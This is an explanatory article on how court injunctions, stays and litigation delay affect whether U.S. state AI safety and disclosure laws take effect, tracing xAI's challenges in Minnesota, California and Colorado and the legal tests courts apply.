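# How Court Injunctions and Litigation Delay Affect Whether AI Safety Rules Take Effect in Time

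## How a court can halt a rule before deciding whether it is lawful

An injunction is a court order that requires someone to do something or to stop doing it. In the United States, companies and advocacy groups that object to a new law often sue the officials who would enforce it and ask a judge to forbid enforcement while the suit goes on. If the judge agrees, the law stays on the books, but officials cannot enforce it against whoever the order protects. Such an order, which lawyers call interim relief, can come within weeks, long before any court has decided whether the law is valid. The word "block" here covers any court order that keeps officials from enforcing a rule, whether it comes early in the case or at the end.

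Timing matters more than usual for laws on artificial intelligence. A lawsuit can run for years, while AI developers release more capable systems every few months, so a rule that spends two years in court may end up applying to systems quite unlike the ones its drafters had in mind.

### Statutes and agency rules

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and a governor or president signs. An agency rule is a regulation that a government body, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, writes under powers that a statute gave it. Someone who challenges a state statute in federal court generally has to show that it conflicts with the federal Constitution or with valid federal law. A challenger to a federal agency rule can also argue that the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required procedure or gave poor reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets these additional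 requirements and lets people whom a rule injures sue the agency.

Most binding AI rules in the United States are state statutes. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), a June Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reports that Congress has stalled on federal regulation and that state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. In December 2025, President Trump tried to slow the states with an executive order that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge their AI laws. But an executive order cannot itself void a state statute, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb points out in *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026). To void one, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

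The same order could still lead to a federal regulation. Under the order, once the Commerce Department released an evaluation, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The evaluation was late, and in June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, described the FCC as in limbo without it. Any standard the FCC adopts would be an agency rule, and the states whose laws it overrides would be the likely challengers.

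For now, the typical case is a company challenging a state statute. The company usually sues in a federal district court, the trial level of the federal system, because its claims rest on the federal Constitution. States are immune from most suits there, but since *Ex parte Young* (1908) the Supreme Court has let challengers sue the official who would enforce the law. This is why attorneys general are the named defendants in the AI cases, such as *X.AI v. Ellison* in Minnesota and *X.AI v. Weiser* in Colorado.

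### The steps of a challenge

Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools is a convenient example because it went through nearly every step in five months. House File 1606 forbids the owner of a website, app or other service to let users turn pictures of identifiable people into realistic nude images. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* exempts tools that require real technical skill from the user and sets a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The challenger is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and the image generator Grok Imagine.

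The governor signed the bill on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Minnesota signed Act prohibiting access to nudification technology*. The state could enforce it from its effective date of 1 August, 86 days later. Companies use this time to prepare, and opponents can use it to bring a pre-enforcement challenge, a suit that starts before the government has applied the law to the challenger. A company need not break the law first, but it must show a credible threat that officials will enforce the law against it.

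The suit begins with a complaint, a document that names the defendant and sets out the legal claims and the order the challenger wants. xAI filed its complaint on 27 July, five days before the effective date. It argued, among other things, that the ban covers too much protected speech. This is a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in all or a large share of its uses, not only as applied to one party. A single district judge hears the case, and the state normally has three weeks after receiving the complaint to answer it or ask for dismissal.

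Filing a complaint does not halt a law. The challenger has to file a separate motion asking the court to do that. A challenger in a hurry asks for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction at the same time, as xAI did on 29 July. The restraining order is the quicker of the two. It is a short emergency order that holds matters in place until the judge can hear argument on the preliminary injunction, and the judge can rule on the request within a day or two, based on the written filings alone. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a restraining order that a judge issues without notice to the other side expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time.

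Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request on 31 July. He pointed out that the company had waited nearly three months after the signing. *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes him as saying that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". The law took effect the next day.

The most important order is the preliminary injunction. It bars the government from enforcing the law while the lawsuit goes on, so in a slow case it can last for years. Both sides file written arguments and sworn statements, and the judge usually holds a short hearing with no jury and few or no witnesses. A ruling takes a few weeks to several months. Judge Frank set a hearing for 19 August and refused the injunction on 4 September, 39 days after the complaint. The *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* page on AI Challenge Watch, Pamela Chestek's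 tracker of suits against state AI laws, gives his main reasons as xAI's lack of diligence and the absence of irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the company was likely to win.

Sometimes the two sides agree to a pause, which a judge can approve without ruling on the motion or deciding the dispute. This is called a stipulated stay. In April 2026, xAI and Colorado jointly asked for a halt to enforcement of the state's AI law, and a magistrate judge (a junior judge who assists the district judges) granted the request (HR Dive, 2026).

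Whoever loses on a preliminary injunction can appeal immediately, although appeals usually have to wait until the case ends. In a suit like this one, the loser has 30 days to appeal. xAI filed its notice the same day. Three judges of a regional court of appeals then hear the matter, and a full appeal commonly takes most of a year or longer. That is too slow for a party who says the harm is happening now, so the loser often asks the appeals court for a faster order that applies in the meantime. If the district judge blocked the law, the state asks for a stay, which suspends the injunction so that the law can apply again. If the district judge refused to block it, the challenger asks for an injunction pending appeal, which halts enforcement while the higher court reviews the refusal.

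xAI asked for the latter and got it. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court in St. Louis, put the Minnesota law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The ban had been in force for 62 days. The trial judge had twice declined to halt it and had not yet said a word about whether it was constitutional.

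A district court refused to halt California's training-data law, AB 2013. xAI had sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, but did not request a preliminary injunction until 16 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to affirm the refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The refusal leaves the law enforceable during the appeal unless a higher court steps in.

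Meanwhile, the original lawsuit continues. The parties exchange documents, question each other's witnesses and ask the judge to rule on the undisputed facts. If facts remain in dispute, the case goes to trial. A year is quick for this process, and several years is not unusual. At final judgment, the judge either upholds the law or declares it invalid, often with a permanent injunction against enforcement, and the loser can appeal again. Minnesota's case was far from final judgment when the Eighth Circuit acted.

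### The four-part test

When a judge rules on a preliminary injunction, the question is not simply whether the law is valid. The standard comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about Navy sonar training off southern California that environmental groups said would injure whales. *Halting Administrative Action in the Supreme Court*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out the test. The challenger must show four things:

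1. It is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning that it will probably win the case in the end.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of harms between the two sides tips in its favor.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

A judge estimates the likelihood of success early, from limited evidence, and can reach the opposite conclusion after hearing all of it. Irreparable harm is harm that a later win in court, including money damages, could not undo. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court held that such harm must be likely, rejecting the Ninth Circuit's view that a mere possibility was enough when the challenger's case was strong. For the balance of harms, the judge compares what the challenger loses if the law applies and later turns out to be invalid with what the state loses if the law is halted and later turns out to be valid. The public interest covers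 people who are not parties to the case, such as those whose photographs a nudification tool might alter.

Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote the underlying logic as an inequality in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). With the letters changed for ease of reading, a judge should grant the injunction if

P × C > (1 − P) × S

where P is the probability that the challenger wins in the end, C is the irreparable harm to the challenger if the judge wrongly refuses, and S is the harm to the other side if the judge wrongly grants. Each side of the inequality is the expected cost of one kind of mistake. Suppose a judge thinks a company has a 70 percent chance of winning. The law should then stay in force only if halting it would do at least 2.3 times as much harm (0.7 divided by 0.3) as enforcing it would do to the company. At 90 percent the ratio is nine to one.

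Nobody measures C or S in practice, and *Winter* reads more like a list of separate requirements than a formula, so a challenger who fails any one of them loses. Frank's ruling in Minnesota fits this reading, since he could refuse the injunction without estimating P. Still, the inequality shows that a judge's early confidence that the challenger will win can outweigh a good deal of harm on the state's side.

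*Nken v. Holder* (2009) sets out the corresponding test for stays. Nken wanted to remain in the country while a court reviewed his deportation case. A statute made it very hard to "enjoin" a deportation, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether he was asking for an injunction or a stay. It held that he was asking for a stay, because an injunction orders a person to act or not to act, whereas a stay suspends the legal authority to act. The Court then listed four considerations that largely overlap with *Winter*'s: a strong showing of likely success, irreparable harm to the applicant, injury to the other parties, and the public interest. It called the first two the most critical and said the last two merge when the government is the opposing party.

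The tests are less settled at the Supreme Court. A party that loses in the court of appeals can ask the justices for emergency help, and the Harvard note finds two inconsistent lines of decisions on what a challenger must show to win an injunction that the lower courts refused. In the older line, the justices required the challenger's rights to be "indisputably clear", though the full Court never adopted that phrase. In the newer line, they have required less. *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), which halted California's pandemic limits on gatherings at home, did not mention a heightened standard. The note defends the older approach, arguing that the Supreme Court should respect the judgment of lower courts and be slow to change the law in force while a case is pending. Until the Court chooses between the two approaches, a state that has won in both lower courts cannot be sure how safe its law is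 from an injunction.

### Halting a federal agency rule

A challenger to a federal agency rule can also use *5 U.S.C. § 705*, part of the APA, which does not apply to state statutes. Its first sentence lets the agency delay its own rule during court review, without a judge's approval, when it "finds that justice so requires". Its second sentence lets the reviewing court postpone the date on which the agency's action takes effect, or otherwise preserve "status or rights", until the review is over, but only "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury".

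A postponement under this provision is called a section 705 stay. It keeps the rule itself from taking effect, rather than restraining the people who enforce it. The Harvard note argues that the words about preserving "status or rights" also let courts issue ordinary injunctions against an agency, and that the practical result is the same. The label still matters, at least in the Supreme Court, where government lawyers regularly argue that a request to halt a rule is really a request for an injunction and must meet the higher standard. Challengers respond that they want a stay and need only meet the standard for one. The Court has not settled the question.

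If the challenger wins at the end of the case, neighboring section 706 directs the court to "set aside" the unlawful rule. Lawyers call that final order vacatur.

### The main AI rules in late 2026

Two of the laws in the table below, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal directly with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Both apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The others cover training data, discrimination and fake nude images, but people have litigated over them, so they show how courts treat AI rules.

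| Rule | What it requires | Signed | Effective date | Has anyone sued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | 29 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 for most duties | No suit found |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI post summaries of their training data, covering 12 categories of information | 28 Sept 2024 | 1 Jan 2026 | Yes. xAI, Dec 2025; injunction refused, appeal filed |
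| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers register, publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours | 19 Dec 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | No suit found |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and users of "high-risk" AI take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and assess its impact | 17 May 2024 | Scheduled for 30 June 2026 | Yes. xAI, April 2026; stipulated stay |
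| Colorado SB 26-189 (replacement) | Companies tell people about automated decisions, let them correct data and, in some cases, give them human review | Legislature passed it in May 2026; governor had said he would sign | 1 Jan 2027 | Unclear. The stay in xAI's suit left room for a new filing |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Services do not let users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people | 7 May 2026 | 1 Aug 2026; halted 2 Oct 2026 | Yes. xAI, July 2026; injunction pending appeal |

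Colorado's replacement law is much weaker than the original. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that opposed the cuts, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC also thought the rewrite might make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

Illinois has since joined California and New York, and *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts all three as states with frontier AI laws. The Illinois act, SB 315, takes effect in 2027 and adds a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own safety policies.

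One company brought every suit in the table. No challenge to either of the two frontier safety laws had come to light by early December 2026, but this is based on news coverage, not a search of court dockets, so a little-noticed or very recent filing is possible. The lack of a known challenge also means different things for the two laws. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes that it carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that found the law intolerable has had plenty of time to sue.

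The RAISE Act does not apply until 1 January 2027. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). xAI sued over AB 2013 three days before its effective date and over the Minnesota ban five days before. If a suit against the RAISE Act followed that pattern, it would be filed in the last week of December.

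A frontier law can also be at risk from a suit against another law. Legal experts cited in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that if the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI in the AB 2013 appeal, its reasoning could extend to the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

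## The legal claims brought against AI rules

Courts decide most requests for a preliminary injunction on the challenger's likelihood of success. In speech cases, a challenger with a strong claim also tends to meet the rest of the *Winter* test, because courts treat even a short loss of speech rights as irreparable harm and see no public interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law.

Speech claims also shift the burden of proof. Once a challenger shows that a law restricts or compels its speech, the government has to justify the law, even at the preliminary injunction stage (*Ashcroft v. ACLU*, 2004). For most other claims, the challenger carries the burden throughout. This is partly why suits against AI laws rely so heavily on the First Amendment.

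### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The protection covers companies, and it covers statements of fact. A law that makes an AI developer publish information about its product therefore raises a constitutional question, and the answer depends mostly on which of three tests the judge picks. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, set them out roughly like this:

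| Test | When a judge applies it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what a speaker says | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law regulates commercial speech | The interest is substantial, and the law directly advances it without going further than necessary | Hard to predict |
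| *Zauderer* (1985) | The law requires purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law stands |

Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio required such advertisements to add that a losing client might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, reasoning that an advertiser has very little interest in withholding facts that keep customers from being misled.

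Judges disagree about how far that reasoning extends beyond advertising. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a Berkeley ordinance that made phone shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, although nobody had accused the shops of deception. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. Companies have since argued that technical disclosures are not "uncontroversial" either. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, courts struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

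The Ninth Circuit's most important ruling for AI developers is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California's AB 587 required large social media companies to post their terms of service and to send the attorney general regular reports on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued. The district judge applied *Zauderer* and refused an injunction. The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024, holding that the category reports were not commercial speech and probably failed strict scrutiny.

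The judges accepted that a company's existing terms of service and moderation policies might count as commercial speech. But they objected to the state supplying categories and asking the company to sort its policies into them, because the answers would reveal its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". One example, in an excerpt of the opinion on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is whether a company treats a post quoting campus-protest rhetoric as hate speech. California settled in early 2025 and gave up those provisions.

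A compelled-speech claim needs little evidence at the start, because a judge can usually see from the statute what a company has to say. The rules most open to this claim are those that require public risk reports, safety frameworks, training-data summaries and labels on AI-generated content. A rule is less vulnerable to the claim when it requires facts about a product than when it requires the company's opinion.

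### Restrictions on content

When a law forbids speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny unless the speech falls into an unprotected category such as fraud, defamation or obscenity. The challenger must first show that the law covers protected speech, and the state must then show that no less restrictive measure would achieve the law's purpose.

*Kohls v. Bonta* shows how quickly a legal challenge can go badly for a state. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. On 17 September California's governor signed two laws against election deepfakes, one of which, AB 2839, took effect immediately. It barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election, and it exempted parody videos only if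 they carried a prominent label. Kohls sued the day the governor signed the laws.

Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October, 15 days after its signing. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but thought there were less restrictive ways to do it, including existing defamation law and other speakers' replies to false videos. He also found that the required label would have filled the entire screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck the law down.

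The companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down the same month for a different reason, holding that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrode it. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields websites from liability for what their users post.

Courts uphold some content restrictions. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's supreme court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. That case concerned real images and the people who shared them, while the nudification ban that xAI is challenging applies to the maker of a tool. Laws against political deepfakes and limits on what chatbots may say are more vulnerable to legal challenge than laws against fake nude images because they cover speech about public affairs.

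Courts have also not settled whether a model's output is anyone's speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech in May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. If higher courts agreed, limits on chatbot output would be much easier to defend. Kohls's video would be protected either way, since a person wrote and published it.

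### Vagueness and trade secrets

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if its terms are so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. Courts demand more precision when a law touches speech. Early in a case, a challenger has to point to particular terms and explain why they leave its own duties unclear. AI laws contain many terms open to this challenge, because legislators have to regulate things for which the industry has no settled vocabulary. Still, judges tolerate broad terms such as "reasonable care", which they have applied for centuries in negligence cases, and a legislature or regulator can often fix a vague term by defining it.

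The trade-secrets claim comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Monsanto had a claim for data it submitted while a statute promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted after the law explicitly allowed disclosure.

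That makes retroactive disclosure rules the most vulnerable. The challenger must identify its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, and show that compliance would reveal them. It must also explain why money would not be an adequate remedy, since the Constitution forbids only uncompensated takings. The challenger's best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public.

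### Interstate commerce and federal preemption

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business. State laws that discriminate in this way almost always fail. If a law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) requires a challenger to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, which takes evidence about costs.

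AI companies complain that one state's rules end up governing models sold across the country. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court held that a law is not invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to frontier developers wherever they are based, so a claim that they discriminate against out-of-state companies looks weak. A rule that forced a company to train a separate model for one state would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the company could quantify the burden.

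Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. This happens when Congress says so in a statute, when federal law occupies an entire field of regulation, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one. The challenger has to identify the preempting federal law. Preemption is mostly a legal question, so a judge can decide it early. Congress has stalled on AI legislation, so challengers have to rely on older statutes such as Section 230, which helps against duties on platforms that host other people's content but much less against duties on a developer to test its own model.

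President Trump's executive order of December 2025 does not by itself override state AI laws. The Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it can override a state law only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a directive from President George W. Bush to state courts did not bind Texas. Bush had told the courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, in line with an international court's judgment. The Justice Department therefore still needs some other ground for a suit, such as a commerce claim.

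A standard from the FCC could provide such a ground, but only if Congress has given the commission authority over AI models. The commission's main statute, from 1934, concerns communication by wire and radio. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the commission's blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules because the commission had given up the regulatory power it would have needed to override them.

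### Claims against federal agency rules

For 40 years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what such a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion.

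The major questions doctrine goes further. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. A plausible reading of an old and general statute is not enough. Challengers can raise both arguments from the statute's text with almost no factual record, so the arguments suit a request for early relief.

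An agency that regulated frontier AI under existing law would be highly vulnerable to the claim that it lacked statutory authority. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies training the largest models, relying on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial capacity. The rule never became final, so no court ruled on it. A reporting duty might have survived a challenge, since the act lets the government survey industry. A requirement to get a license before training a model would have been far harder to justify under the act. State legislatures do not face this problem, because they do not need Congress's permission to legislate.

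### How *Moody* made facial challenges harder

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, brought facial challenges that focused mainly on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the laws might also have covered direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services, which the lower courts had barely considered.

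Under *Moody*, a court that hears a facial challenge on speech grounds first identifies the full range of the law's applications. It then decides which are unconstitutional, and strikes the law down only if they substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The challenger now has to gather evidence early in the case, including evidence about products and companies other than its own.

The *Moody* decision has delayed challengers. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against one part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a children's online safety law, but lifted the rest because the lower court had not done the *Moody* analysis. NetChoice filed a new motion and won again seven months later, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Companies can avoid that analysis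 by challenging a law only as it applies to them. Meta, TikTok and Google each did so over California's limits on addictive feeds for minors, but the same court denied all three motions in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

*Moody* gives little protection to a law that mostly regulates protected speech. Judge Mendez blocked the deepfake law three months after *Moody* because he concluded that it had few legitimate applications compared with its unconstitutional ones.

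### *X.AI v. Bonta*

AB 2013 has received closer court scrutiny than any other AI disclosure law. It requires a "high-level summary" of training data that covers, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data. The requirement covers systems released as far back as January 2022. The law exempts some security, aviation and defense systems but has no exemption for small companies.

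The statute does not specify how detailed a summary has to be. Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted quite general summaries without suing. xAI posted a limited disclosure on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued.

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January, claimed that the law took xAI's trade secrets without compensation, compelled its speech and was too vague. xAI attacked the law on its face only for vagueness, and brought the speech and takings claims only as the law applied to itself. After *Moody*, this spared xAI from analyzing every developer in the market, but it had to be specific about its own practices.

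Judge Jesus Bernal heard argument on 23 February and refused the injunction in early March. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) goes through the order claim by claim. The judge found that xAI had standing, the right to bring the suit, because it faced a credible threat of enforcement. xAI had made only a partial disclosure and evidently wished to reveal no more, and the state had refused to rule out enforcement.

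Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Such claims are awkward for any company with a real secret, since it has to describe what it wants to hide. But courts accept evidence under seal, so xAI could have offered more.

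The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal began with *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit decision about an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices. Under that decision, courts apply strict scrutiny to a duty to speak directly to the public unless the speech is commercial. He found that the summaries were probably commercial because they help people choose between AI models. xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to root out bias in training data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a supporter of the bill and did not appear in the statute.

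He then declined to apply *Zauderer* because he thought the case too far removed from misleading advertising, though he was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial. Applying intermediate scrutiny, he said xAI's argument that no consumer could use the information strained credulity. He left the question of whether California had demanded more than it needed for a fuller record. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which falls short of a likelihood.

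Both sides can criticize that reasoning. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has to prove that its law goes no further than necessary. If the record was not yet sufficient to settle that question, a judge could fairly have held that against California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting the state, argues that Bernal should have applied *Zauderer* from the start, since the Berkeley phone case had already extended it beyond deception. The Ninth Circuit could therefore agree that xAI loses, but for quite different reasons.

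The vagueness claim failed for now. xAI objected that the statute does not define "dataset", but it had used the word throughout its own complaint and appeared to understand it. Bernal also held that an open-ended list of topics can still give fair notice.

xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026, more than eight months after the refusal, and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. At the argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

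In *Kohls*, a video maker got nearly all of a content law blocked in 15 days, but xAI, with some of the country's leading appellate lawyers, has not gotten a disclosure law blocked, even temporarily.

### Would xAI's theory also threaten the frontier safety laws?

Sokhansanj argues that it would, and that xAI's reading of *Zauderer* would also call into question many disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment.

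xAI sets out its reading most fully in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed at the Supreme Court three weeks after losing before Bernal. It says commercial speech is only speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction". *Zauderer* covers only corrections to misleading advertisements. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a government restricts commercial speech, and never when it compels a silent company to talk.

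Under those rules, SB 53 would clearly lose the protection of the lenient tests, because a published safety framework neither proposes a sale nor corrects an advertisement, and the developer might otherwise have said nothing. Sokhansanj is therefore right about which test would apply, but it is less certain that the law would fail it. Preventing mass-casualty accidents is about as compelling as a state interest gets, and more compelling than helping consumers compare chatbots. The law is weaker on tailoring. SB 53 already has developers report safety incidents to the state in confidence, and a challenger would ask why they could not submit the frameworks the same way.

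Existing precedent may be a bigger problem for SB 53 than Sokhansanj's argument suggests. The part of the children's design code that the Ninth Circuit kept blocked in August 2024 required companies to assess how their products might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court applied strict scrutiny because the state was asking businesses for opinions. A frontier developer's framework also contains many judgments about which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards suffice. Litigation over two California climate-reporting laws also raises doubts about SB 53. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* left both laws in force, but in November 2025 the Ninth Circuit halted the one requiring reports on climate-related financial risk and left the emissions-reporting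 law in force. The Ninth Circuit gave no reasons, so the comparison with SB 53 is limited.

SB 53 has good defenses against such claims, because it lets developers choose their own thresholds and redact trade secrets, and it does not require anyone to take a position on race or hate speech. xAI itself appears to be complying with SB 53. It put its limited AB 2013 disclosure in a document titled *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and "frontier AI framework" is the term SB 53 uses for the safety plan it requires.

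The challengers' best reply to Sokhansanj is that the alternative puts no limit on what states can make companies disclose. xAI argues in its brief that if a state may compel any product information that reduces an "information asymmetry" between buyer and seller, it could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs publish the hours of its junior bankers. Forrest's question at the argument suggests that at least one judge takes this seriously. xAI also concedes in a footnote that health and safety warnings may still qualify for *Zauderer* because of their long history, so narrowing the doctrine need not eliminate warnings on medicine bottles.

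That concession helps AI laws less than it might seem to. A framework dozens of pages long is not much like a warning label. The Oregon drug law that xAI attacks in the same brief requires companies to report to a state agency, which then publishes what is not secret, so a state could not be sure of avoiding a challenge under xAI's theory just by having companies report to an agency instead of directly to the public.

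A Ninth Circuit ruling binds federal courts in California and eight other western states, so the immediate danger is geographically limited. A challenge to the RAISE Act would go before the Second Circuit, which upheld labels on mercury-containing products in 2001 without requiring that they correct any deception, and a challenge to Illinois's law would go before the Seventh. Only the Supreme Court could unsettle all three laws at once. It could do so through the drug companies' petition in the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, which asks it to reject the Ninth Circuit's approach. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views on the petition, a step they take in about a dozen cases a term, according to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (Morgan, 2026).

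### Which AI rules are most exposed

The table ranks four types of state AI rule from most to least exposed to legal challenge. The top of the ranking is based on court rulings, while the bottom relies more on legal doctrine because companies have so far sued over speech and disclosure, not testing.

| Type of rule | Strongest claim against it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Content bans | Restriction on protected speech, under strict scrutiny | Election deepfake law struck down; nudification ban halted pending appeal |
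| Public disclosure | Compelled speech; taking of trade secrets | AB 587 reports blocked; AB 2013 still in force |
| Confidential reporting to the state | Compelled speech, if the report calls for opinions | Children's design code assessments blocked; no known suit over SB 53's incident reports |
| Testing and security duties | Vagueness, interstate commerce or preemption | No ruling found on a frontier AI law |

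Content bans come first because the state has to meet the hardest test and because a facial challenge remains practical, even after *Moody*, when most of what a law forbids is protected speech. Public disclosure covers a wide range. A count of data points is close to an ingredient list, while an essay on the social dangers of one's own product is close to what the Ninth Circuit rejected in *X Corp.*

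Confidential reporting removes most of the trade-secret problem and some of the speech problem, since the company is not addressing the public. But a court can still block a confidential reporting requirement if the question companies must answer is badly designed. The Ninth Circuit blocked the design code's assessment requirement even though the code kept the assessments out of public records.

Testing and security duties are the least vulnerable to free-speech challenges because they regulate conduct. A law that requires a developer to protect its model's weights from theft, or to run a test before release, does not compel speech, and courts generally uphold economic regulation of that sort if it has any rational basis. The law becomes more vulnerable if it also requires the developer to publish the results.

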